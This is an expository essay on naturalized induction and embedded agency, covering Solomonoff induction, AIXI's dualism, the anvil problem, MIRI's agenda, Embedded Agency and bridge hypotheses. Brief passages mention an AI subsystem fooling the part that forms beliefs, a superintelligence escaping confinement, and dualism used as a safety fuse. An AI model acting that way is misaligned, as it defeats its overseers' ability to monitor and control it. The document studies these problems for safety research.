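# Embedded agency, self-location and naturalized induction as foundations for Friendly AI

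## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and agents that are part of their world

Naturalized induction is the problem of specifying how an agent should learn about the world when its own computations are physical events in that world. The standard mathematical ideals of learning and choice leave this problem out. Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter built on it in 2000, both place the reasoner outside the world, connected to it only by a data channel. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that draws power, gives off heat, can break, and obeys the same physics as everything around it. Such a machine is an *embedded agent*, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about.

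Interest in the problem comes largely from research on "Friendly AI". Some people in that field think the problem must be solved before anyone can properly specify a safe and powerful AI, while others think fairly simple changes to the existing idealized models are enough.

### Friendly AI as an optimisation process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used "Friendly AI" for an AI whose effects on the world are good for people. He had doubts about the term "AI", and warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He divided the work into keeping a precisely specified goal constant while the system rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the system to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by default. He thought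 the last was the hard part. An AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its reward total, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He used "Friendliness" for the end and "Friendly AI theory" for the technical means to it.

An optimisation process is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) measures this by ranking all possible outcomes by the process's preferences and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one it reached. The base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal is the power of the process in bits. If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the process reaches the fourth best, the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the process has exerted 8 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.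 In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate this figure for most real problems, but defends it as a standard for judging practical methods.

He chose the word "process" because optimisation doesn't require a single mind. Natural selection has no mind, yet it produces rabbits, and building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science rather than one clever optimiser. The definition also leaves open whether a machine really thinks.

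The measure ignores the resources an optimiser uses, so a blind search through every possibility scores as many bits as a shortcut that finds the same answer. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that uses resources efficiently. If we ignore resources, we can describe some optimisers very briefly. A few lines specify a perfect chess player: follow every line of play to its end, then choose a move that guarantees the best result. No computer could run that, but it is easy to see why it would play perfectly. A similar description of a *Friendly optimisation process* would specify a process that steers the world towards outcomes good for people, precisely enough to explain why it does so.

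Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial but leave "driving a car or surviving in nature" unsolved, because even defining those tasks well is hard. He offered AIXI as a candidate for the missing definition, and AIXI starts from Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is a four-step method for predicting each bit in a string from the bits before it.

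1. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and take every program that prints a string of bits. Each program is a hypothesis about the source of the data. (The programs follow a coding rule under which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights in the next step from exceeding 1.)
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. One more bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the *universal prior*, a precise form of Occam's preference for simple explanations.
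3. As each bit of data arrives, strike out every program that printed something else.
4. To predict, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the weight of all survivors that print a next bit.

The weight of a string x is ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Hutter equivalently describes ξ(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with x if coin flips fill its input tape.

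A toy example with only three programs shows the arithmetic. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 0 forever. Program B is 4 bits long and alternates 1 and 0. Program C is 6 bits long and repeats 110.

| Program | Length | Output | Starting weight | Share before any data | Share after the first bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0000… | 8/64 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1010… | 4/64 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
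| C | 6 bits | 1101… | 1/64 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

Before any data, the predictor assigns probability 5/13 to a first bit of 1. The first bit is 1, which rules out A. This reduces the total weight, but B still has four times the weight of C. B prints a 0 next and C prints a 1, so the predictor now assigns probability 4/5 to a 0. If the next bit is a 1 instead, that rules out B too and leaves only C.

When all programs are included, the method's total expected error is bounded. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that specifies μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all time, stays below ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to specify, the bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards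 zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The predictor's *hypothesis space*, the set of possible worlds to which it can give nonzero probability, contains every computable source of data.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approach the right weights from below, but it can never be sure how close it has come.

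### AIXI

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, AIXI also acts, in a repeating cycle. In cycle k, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation (say, a camera image) and a reward (a number). The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards.

A hypothesis is now a program that takes in the agent's actions and prints percepts. The weights are the same as before, and so is the elimination: a program drops out once it prints a percept that the agent did not receive. AIXI follows the policy that this rule selects:

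AIXI's policy = argmax_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

- p is a policy, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. It ranges over all policies that agree with the actions the agent has already taken.
- q is an environment program. It ranges over all programs that, given the actions so far, print exactly the percepts so far.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight under the universal prior.
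- V(p, q) is the sum of the rewards from the current cycle k to a final cycle m, the horizon, when p and q run together.
- Σ_q adds over all these programs, and argmax_p picks the policy with the largest total.

AIXI performs the action that the winning policy gives for cycle k, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose two programs, of 4 and 6 bits, have survived and one cycle remains. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Left scores 1/16 × 1 = 4/64 and right scores 1/64 × 3 = 3/64, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program gave 5 for right, AIXI would press right.

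Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he labels its universal optimality a claim that he expects to hold. His examples show why Solomonoff's guarantee does not carry over to action. In one example, there are two possible environments, and the agent's first action fixes all later rewards at 1 ("heaven") or 0 ("hell"). The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so an agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot do well in both, however intelligent it is. Hutter proves the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

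AIXI inherits the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, so Hutter also constructed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only policies that are programs of at most l bits and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and Hutter admits only programs for which a proof of bounded length shows that the estimate is never too high. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle, after a one-off search for proofs that typically takes far more. At l = 1,000 the factor 2^l is already about 10^301, so AIXItl is far too slow to use even though it is computable.

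### The boundary between agent and environment

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. One carries actions to the environment and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, compares the two shared tapes to slits in an otherwise complete wall.

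AIXI's separation from its environment limits what it can believe. AIXI treats its actions as free inputs. An environment program must return a percept for any string of actions, and it never computes which action comes next. AIXI uses each program to predict what would follow each possible action, then chooses the best action. Even a program that describes the agent's computer down to the last transistor receives the action from outside, as if that computer had not produced it.

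Soares illustrates the loss with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, but to crack it the agent must first reverse a hash, which takes a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The result therefore depends on both the agent's action and how much computing it did beforehand. An environment program receives only the action. If two agents both crack the box, but one gives off much more heat than the other, they send the program the same symbol, so it must respond to both in the same way. Soares concludes that no environment in Hutter's framework captures the game.

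An agent that models its own reasoning as outside the world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs, is called *dualistic* or *Cartesian*, after Descartes's division of mind from body. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can affect it. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

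AIXI's dualism is separate from its uncomputability, though people often confuse the two. The dualism lies in the form of AIXI's hypotheses, which treat actions as arriving from outside, and it would remain even if a magical computer could run AIXI. AIXItl is computable and has the same two tapes. Conversely, Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that predicts its own actions and its percepts with the same set of programs, which removes the dualism from its beliefs, but the variant is still uncomputable.

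The confusion is understandable, because both facts help keep AIXI out of its own hypothesis space. The programs in that space take actions as inputs and do not compute them. No ordinary program could reproduce AIXI's choices anyway, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Making the agent computable does not automatically put it in the space. Soares describes a hypothetical predictor that considers only programs shorter than l bits that take at most t steps per turn. The predictor needs more than t steps per turn to run them all, and so does any world that contains it. Such a world is therefore not among the hypotheses, and the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. Soares cites AIXItl as an example, which is slightly imprecise, since Hutter's final version of AIXItl bounds the candidate policies rather than the environment programs. However,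 Hutter's paper also contains a bounded prior over environments, to which the argument applies directly.

The *anvil problem* is the best-known objection to dualistic agents. Imagine that AIXI, running on a hypothetical computer powerful enough for it, controls a robot that could drop an anvil on that computer. Every hypothesis AIXI considers takes actions as input and outputs percepts, cycle after cycle, so AIXI evaluates dropping the anvil by comparing the percepts and rewards that might follow. According to the objection, it cannot represent the outcome a person would expect, where its reasoning stops and nothing is left to choose the next action. It might then destroy its own hardware during an experiment because the next percepts looked promising. Defenders of AIXI have several replies, including that an endless run of blank percepts with the lowest reward represents death well enough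 for any agent's purposes.

Hutter himself raised a related worry in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost flat, then stop for good before it has time to learn from the mistake. He concluded that an embodied robot needs some built-in ability to survive. An agent without dualistic beliefs would face the same problem, because it too would have only one life to learn in.

### Naturalized induction and self-location

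Soares describes Solomonoff's achievement as stating a problem exactly, with his predictor as the idealised solution. The problem statement defines an environment (any program that prints bits), a predictor's score in each environment (the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next), and the weight of each environment (2^(−program length)). The problem of *naturalized induction* is to specify just as exactly how an embedded agent should learn, given that its computations are physical events in the world it models. Soares thinks an exact answer would almost certainly be uncomputable too. He wants one because, like Solomonoff's, it would provide concepts for judging practical systems. In 2015 he wrote that the problem was not yet well understood.

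Embedded agents also have to link their hypotheses to their observations. Solomonoff's predictor does not, because the output of each program it considers is defined as the predicted data. A hypothesis that describes a whole physical world needs a further belief to connect the description to what the agent sees, and researchers call this belief a bridge hypothesis if it can be revised. *Self-location* is the task of working out which part of a described world is oneself, or carries one's own observations. Suppose a world contains two identical computers running the same agent, one in a red room and one in a blue room. A complete description of that world includes both machines but does not identify which one the agent is. Until the cameras switch on, the agent cannot tell which colour it is about to see, even though it knows all the physics.

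By 2014 the researchers who posed the problem of naturalized induction had split off five subproblems that are specific to it:

- *Solomonoff bug-spotting*: find out where approximations to AIXI break down, for instance by giving the anvil problem a formal statement.
- *Hypothesis idiom selection*: choose the formal language for hypotheses, which might be programs, automata or the models of mathematical logic.
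- *Expressivity*: decide how wide the hypothesis space has to be and how wide it may be, given that humans are themselves unsure whether physics allows such things as time travel or computation beyond Turing machines.
- *First-person reductionism*: say formally what a bridge hypothesis is, and which of them deserve more probability before any data arrive.
- *Anthropics*: work out what a reasoner should conclude from the fact that it exists, including in cases where it has been copied or does not know where in the world it is.

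## Why some researchers put the problem near the base of Friendly AI

Some researchers want to solve naturalized induction early because they think nobody can say precisely what a Friendly AI should do without it. Anyone who claims that a machine will reliably pursue a good goal has to explain what it means for a physical machine to pursue a goal well. That explanation needs several things:

1. *A set of possible worlds.* The designers don't know everything about the world the machine will run in, so "well" has to mean well across a range of worlds. Since the machine is a physical object, each of those worlds has to contain it.
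2. *A prior over those worlds.* A machine that does well in one world may do badly in another, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell. Judging it overall requires a weight for each world.
3. *A way for the machine to find itself.* Until the machine can tell which part of a described world carries its observations and which events are its choices, it can neither learn which world it is in nor work out what its choices would change.
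4. *A score.* Someone has to say how well each possible history of the world meets the goal, which is difficult when the goal refers to things such as people or diamonds.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made most of this argument in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. They put naturalized induction under the first question, so it would matter even if everyone agreed on what goals the machine should have.

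Soares and Fallenstein consider rating an agent by the expected utility of building it, with the preferences written as a utility function (a number for each outcome). The hard part is specifying a set of possibilities and a probability for each, which an expected value requires and this shortcut does not provide. Solomonoff supplied both for a predictor outside the world. An embedded agent cannot reuse his set of all programs, because many of them contain nothing that runs the agent and so cannot be the world it lives in. Soares and Fallenstein left open how to identify the programs that do contain a given agent, and what form a preference for simplicity should take among them.

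The argument concerns what designers need to know to justify confidence in a machine. The agenda says that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce a superintelligence, but would be unlikely to produce one that served human interests.

### Testing, theory and computer chess

Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment from 2002 to argue that engineers can't rely on testing a machine instead of theorising about it. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this design in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant, because the simulation would have left out surroundings that the circuit depended on.

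A superintelligent machine could find much stranger shortcuts. The agenda therefore calls for understanding exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why the practical system should solve it, because extensive testing and a gut feeling that the results will carry over are not enough. Nobody can explain why a practical system works before it exists, but researchers can already study the problem it is meant to solve.

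These researchers use computer chess as their model for this kind of work. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that hid a human player. Poe accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do algebra, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if a player's own moves did, the opponent's would not. He concluded that no mere machine could play chess.

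Claude Shannon's 1950 description of the perfect chess player removes the difficulty. The possible lines of play form a tree, and the player works backwards from its ends to find the best result that the side to move can force from each position.

The idea of a complete game tree also explains what a practical program is doing when it looks ten moves ahead and then counts the pieces. It is estimating the value that the tree would give to the position. Its designers can ask how large the error is and whether a deeper search reduces it. Without the idea of the tree, counting the pieces is just a rule that has worked so far. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for general intelligence, and naturalized induction would be part of it.

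The comparison gives good support to the modest claim that an ideal nobody can run may still help people judge methods they can run, but much less to the claim that the ideal has to come first. The agenda grants that applications have often come before theory, but argues that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. Chess is also an easier problem because the player is not on the board, so a chess program never has to locate itself in the position it is analyzing.

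Some people thought parts of the agenda sounded more like general AI theory than safety research. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a full account of naturalized induction could help people build capable systems, since it might show which priors suit an embedded agent. But they expect it to help people trying to build safe systems more, because those people need to know why their heuristics work.

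They also consider leaving some of the theory to early AI systems, and accept this for any part where the systems' work can be trusted. But it is risky to hand over a task before understanding it. For example, someone who doesn't understand probability theory couldn't ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. They could only ask it to find good ways of changing its confidence in things, and would struggle to tell whether it had answered the right question.

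### Clean designs and ad hoc ones

AIXI is a partial success by the standard of the chess comparison. It is an ideal solution to a precisely stated problem, but the problem leaves out the agent's own hardware. Several commenters on *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Rob Bensinger's blog post on the failings of dualistic agents, argued about how much such a solution is worth.

Yudkowsky wrote there that Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another theorist of idealised AI, were fairly close to describing a clean naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power, and certainly much closer to that than Eurisko was to AIXI. Eurisko was a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own problem-solving rules. Yudkowsky thought programs of this kind would change themselves in such an ad hoc way that they would have no stable properties anyone could specify, and that nobody could add such properties later. This objection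 had little to do with dualism.

He therefore wanted a cleaner system. But he thought AIXI would fail as a conceptual foundation because of Solomonoff induction itself, rather than because of what Hutter had added, so he counted naturalized induction as part of the work toward Friendly AI.

Bensinger was more worried about where researchers would spend their time. He doubted that dualistic designs would ever grow into a working general intelligence, so he did not see their behaviour as the main danger. He called them "shiny objects" that would distract the people best suited to work on Friendliness, those who like simple, transparent systems with stable goals. He expected that while those people pursued an unproductive approach, someone using quick and sloppy search methods would build general intelligence first. The most capable AI systems since then have indeed come from large-scale training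 rather than from AIXI-like designs. However, his main worry was the distraction, and the comments contain no evidence that AIXI diverted many people from other work.

A commenter, Adele_L, suggested that dualism might even be useful as a safety fuse. An AI looking for more computing power might reprogram nearby hardware without recognizing it as its own, and so destroy itself. Programmers might also have a dualistic AI design its successor, then switch off the AI, check the design and build the successor. Bensinger replied that they could not rely much on the AI's intelligence for this, because it lacks defined hypotheses about self-modification. He also did not understand the mistakes of dualistic agents well enough to be confident of anticipating them.

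Another commenter, V_V, doubted that the distinction was fundamental. Humans start out as intuitive dualists, and many revise that view once they learn what drugs and injuries do to the brain. A smart enough agent might do the same, provided it could learn safely. This seems a good reason to doubt that an agent has to start with the right picture of itself. But a given design may not be able to represent the better picture once it has the evidence, as humans evidently can. Bensinger himself acknowledged that some crude hack might make AIXI's errors irrelevant in practice, so that nobody would need to abandon Solomonoff induction.

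### Why self-modification needs the same theory

Yudkowsky ended his comment by connecting the problem to stable self-modification, the ability of a system to rewrite itself without losing its purpose. A system that edits its own code has to predict what the changed hardware will compute and how those computations will affect the world. To do this, it needs to know which physical object produces its decisions and to have hypotheses in which those decisions are physical events.

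A small example shows how a dualistic agent can go wrong. Suppose an agent can install an update that earns an immediate reward of 1. Ten more cycles follow, each worth 1 if the agent chooses well and 0 if it chooses badly. The update also scrambles the memory the agent uses to choose, so every later choice will be bad. Installing it therefore earns 1 in total, and refusing it earns 10.

Suppose one of AIXI's environment programs is right about the rewards and accepts each action as AIXI sends it. The policy supplies the ten later choices from outside the program, so AIXI evaluates both options as if an intact agent will make those choices. It gets 1 + 10 = 11 for installing the update and 10 for refusing, so this program counts in favour of installing. Another program could represent the damage by altering AIXI's actions after the update, and some proposed repairs rely on this possibility.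 But AIXI would have to give such programs enough weight before installing anything. The designers could forbid this particular update by hand, but they could not list in advance every change that a self-improving system might consider.

Yudkowsky had made a broader version of the argument in an October 2013 conversation about strategy, which MIRI published as a transcript. He called each self-modification a potentially critical failure because a bad change to the code can permanently warp what the system does, whereas learning a new fact changes the data inside a fixed set of algorithms. He also expected superintelligence to change conditions that had stayed fixed throughout testing. He would trust a thousand successful draws from a barrel to predict the next one if the draws were independent and came from the same distribution, but he did not think 10,000 simulated runs and one real-world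 run met that condition.

He concluded that an architecture designed for Friendliness from the start can leave many of its parts fairly unconstrained. If a part outputs mathematical proofs, for example, it hardly matters what produces them, as long as the producer is not a hostile superintelligence that can escape its confinement. He was also basically happy to include a well-understood statistical vision system. He was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness to a finished system not designed for it. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who took part in the conversation, doubted that designers had to build safety in from the ground up.

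An agent would need more than a good model of its own hardware to improve itself safely. If it could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent must trust its successor for more general reasons, perhaps because the successor reasons in a similar way and the agent's own reasoning is sound.

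This natural argument runs into a problem in formal logic. A consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot use it to certify a successor that relies on the same system. Under the self-modification argument, naturalized induction is therefore one of several requirements. The argument is also compatible with a system working from an adequate model of the machine it runs on, even if no one has a finished theory.

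### Self-location in the four areas of *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) reorganised the problems in the earlier agenda around the fact that an agent is inside its world. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures, with Emmy, a robot inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The paper uses these complications to divide the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, but stresses that these areas overlap.

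Decision theory deals with choosing an action. Alexei can consider each possible input to the game and pick the best. But Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world, and she will make only one. To work out what would follow from the others, she has to treat her action as a variable separate from the rest of the world, and treat everything else as depending on it.

This is hard to do even when the agent knows everything. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, cares only about money, and knows its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which pays the agent whatever amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets $x, and if it takes $10 it gets $y". If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement of this form, P, is "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes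 $10 it gets $0".

- If P had a proof, the agent would eventually find it and take the $5.
- It would then get 5, so the claim about taking 5 would be true. The claim about taking 10 would be true as well, because in logic a false condition implies anything.
- A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logic can establish this.
- Löb's theorem states that if a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

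So with enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It never discovers its mistake about the $10, because the mistake stops it from taking the $10. Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same error when it reasons about that case.

Self-location matters more directly when the world contains copies or near-copies of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copies are bound to choose alike. An agent that counts only its own body as itself will defect, leaving both copies with the worse result, while one that treats its decision as settling what both copies do will cooperate. Near-copies make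 the problem harder, and Soares and Fallenstein ask what the agent should conclude about a program that uses a different programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

**Embedded world-models** is the area that includes naturalized induction and the question of how to reason when several copies of oneself exist. Emmy cannot fit a fully detailed model of the world inside her head, so in the usual Bayesian picture the true world is not among her hypotheses. Her predictions can still be only a limited amount worse than those of any hypothesis she starts with. But her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong, which matters a great deal if she has to act on them.

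An embedded agent has to find itself in its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that keeps its introspective self-knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and connects the two with a bridge hypothesis. Each hypothesis about the universe describes a world as if seen from outside. They aren't sure that this is the right structure, and they write that it is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning."

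**Robust delegation** concerns trust in a more capable successor, assistant or later self. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging, but Emmy's future self is part of her environment. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference, in her case, between building a successor that shares her goals and keeping her own goals the same over time. Self-location therefore extends into the future, because she has to work out which later process will carry out her plans and whether it will still share her goals.

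People trust their future selves without predicting every detail of what they will do. Someone visiting a new city plans the driving route but not each step, and trusts their later self with the rest. It is harder to give a formal agent the right amount of trust. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own proofs becomes inconsistent, and one that trusts its future self for no reason may put a task off forever, because it can always do it later.

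**Subsystem alignment** is about conflicts between the agent's own parts. A house-building agent might create a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, regardless of the rest of the house. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent in which one part forms accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the tracking part becomes much more capable, it may fool the part that forms beliefs instead of achieving anything. Conflicts can also arise by accident, when a search through many possible programs selects one that optimises for something other than the agent's goal.

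Self-location seems less central to subsystem alignment than to the other areas, because an agent that has found its own hardware still has to discover which computations on that hardware serve its goals.

Naturalized induction also depends on other unsolved problems, so "near the base" is a fairer description than "at the base". One of these problems is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone may know exactly how a complicated marble machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about is in this position, because it cannot work out everything that the world, including itself, will do. Soares and Fallenstein think a theory of logical uncertainty is probably necessary even to state the problem of naturalized induction formally. Researchers may therefore have to solve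 several of these problems together.

### Removing confusion

Demski and Garrabrant worry that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, because the concepts stop working when the agent moves inside its world. They think developers would be in a bad position if they still relied on such concepts while building powerful systems. They don't present this list as a set of faults that future AI systems will have. They don't expect real systems to cause disasters by being "bad at counterfactuals", and they don't imagine anyone writing an AI in second-order logic. Like the complete chess tree, a solution to naturalized induction need not be a blueprint for anything people would run.

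Garrabrant explained the approach in the comments under *Embedded Agents*, the post that opened the online version of the work in 2018. He thought most safety researchers plan backwards from what a safe system requires, find problems in their plans and try to fix them. He preferred to work forwards from whatever he could understand until the larger problem looked easier, and he compared the difference to the one between science and engineering. He added that working forwards is more likely to help if powerful AI is a long way off, and that its results are more likely to survive big changes in the field.

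This claim is weaker than the one in the 2014 agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein held that some theory must come first. *Embedded Agency* presents its problems as an intellectual puzzle and leaves aside the long argument over whether safety requires particular insights. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a critic cannot refute it by pointing out that no AI has yet failed for lack of a theory of counterfactuals. But it gives less guidance, since nobody can say how much confusion researchers must clear up before it is safe to build anything.

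Demski and Garrabrant mention the practical hope that developers would rely less on brute-force search and trial and error. A later argument for this research expands on the idea. In modern machine learning, developers choose a training objective and leave most of the design to gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score. The result is a complicated system that they could not have built by hand and find hard to understand. With a better theory of how embedded agents optimise, they might be able to design more of the system deliberately. They could then check what each component is optimising for and what topics it is reasoning about, and limit how much effort it puts into a problem.

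Evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things, which illustrates the danger of leaving design to search. But evolution also built human brains without understanding anything, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. Search can therefore produce intelligence without a theory, so a theory would have to justify itself by making systems easier to understand and trust. It would also have to lead to practical design methods that work well enough for developers to prefer them to training. Solving naturalized induction would not guarantee that such methods follow or that developers would prefer them.

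## What a solution would have to specify

A theory of naturalized induction has to specify what an embedded agent's hypotheses contain, how much weight each gets, and what counts as learning well. The blog series *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) begins with a toy agent called Cai.

### Cai's grid of tiles

Cai receives a sequence of colours and has to predict the next ones. So far it has received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai assumes that it is a black tile at the centre of a grid of nine tiles, each of them black, white or grey, which change according to fixed laws. It takes each group of four colours as a reading of its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. (Words like "assumes" are shorthand. Cai's predictions come out as they would if it held the belief.)

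To predict colours from tiles, Cai needs a physics (a layout of the grid and laws for how it changes) and a bridge hypothesis that connects the shades of the tiles to the colours in its data. Bensinger gives two such combinations that fit everything Cai has seen.

- **Hypothesis A** has the simpler bridge. Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The physics is more complicated. Grey and white tiles that touch swap shades, but a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
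- **Hypothesis B** has the simpler physics. Touching grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else ever changes. The bridge is the same as in A with one exception, which is that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

A grey tile that touches two white ones turns both grey. The bottom row stays black, so the hypotheses first differ in the top row.

| Step | Colours (south, west, north, east) | Top row under A | Top row under B |
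|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white | white, white, white |
| 2 | CYYY | white, white, grey | white, white, grey |
| 3 | CYCM | white, black, white | white, grey, white |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, grey | grey, white, grey |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | white, black, white | white, grey, white |

At step 3, Cai sees cyan to the north. Under A the northern tile is black, while under B it is grey and only looks cyan. Under B, the grey tile would turn the upper-left corner grey at step 4, and that corner, which Cai can't see, would turn the western tile grey at step 5. B therefore predicts magenta in the west, while A predicts yellow.

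The choice of prior affects Cai's expectations. Suppose, for illustration, that A takes 40 bits to describe its physics and 10 to describe its bridge, while B takes 25 bits for each. Both total 50 bits, so both start with a weight of 2^(−50). If these are the only two hypotheses, Cai gives each prediction a probability of one half.

If the prior counts only the physics, B is 15 bits shorter than A, which makes it 2^15, or 32,768, times as likely, and Cai is almost certain of magenta. If the prior instead counts every bit of the bridge twice, A comes to 60 bits and B to 75, so A is 32,768 times as likely and Cai is almost certain of yellow. The data and the hypotheses are the same in all three cases.

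The next group of colours would eliminate at least one of these hypotheses. But an agent often has to act before the deciding evidence arrives, and other hypotheses will always agree on everything it has seen. A solution has to specify how to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics.

### Bridges that are too free or too rigid

If bridges add no bits to a hypothesis's length, any object can account for any experience. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of a single apricot, with each atom given its own bridge to some complex experience. Suppose the apricot takes 5 bits to describe. Its total is then 5 bits, which easily beats the 50 bits of A and B. But it is useless for prediction, because for each of the 81 possible groups of four colours, some set of bridges makes the apricot produce that group next. All 81 versions are equally short, so Cai would give each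 group a probability of 1/81.

Counting the length of the bridges too solves this, but not immediately. Specifying one of three colours takes about 1.6 bits, so bridges that list the 16 colours so far take about 25 bits, and the apricot takes 30 bits in all, which is still shorter than A or B. But the list grows with every new colour, while A and B stay the same length as long as their predictions succeed. By the 29th colour, the apricot takes more than 50 bits.

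Making bridges too rigid causes the opposite mistake. The simplest rule is that a thing exists exactly when Cai experiences it. Cai would then conclude that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta patches, arranged like its sensations. That world would have no hidden corner tile to turn the western tile grey, so Cai couldn't consider hypothesis B.

The designers could also build in one bridge rule and make the agent certain of it, but they aren't certain themselves how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change. People have been badly wrong about their own hardware. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and it took dissection and microscopes to show that it processes information.

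An AI still needs a bridge even when it can observe its hardware in detail. Suppose an AI converts its visual field into ones and zeros and then examines its own transistors under a microscope. It sees positive and negative voltages, but it has to work out which voltage represents a 1. Bridges can also connect an agent's decisions to the movements of its motors, or its sense of how much memory it is using to the size of the machine that runs it.

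### Does a predictor need bridge hypotheses?

Some readers thought Cai could do without bridges. Cai could write A and B as computer programs that print colours. Each program could turn tiles into colours in a separate section or mix that rule in with everything else, and the output would be the same. On this view, a bridge is just a convenient way to organise a prediction. The physicist Markus Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* also puts prediction first. Müller asks what an agent should expect to observe next, and argues that puzzles such as whether a person survives teletransportation persist because this question is hard to answer from an external perspective.

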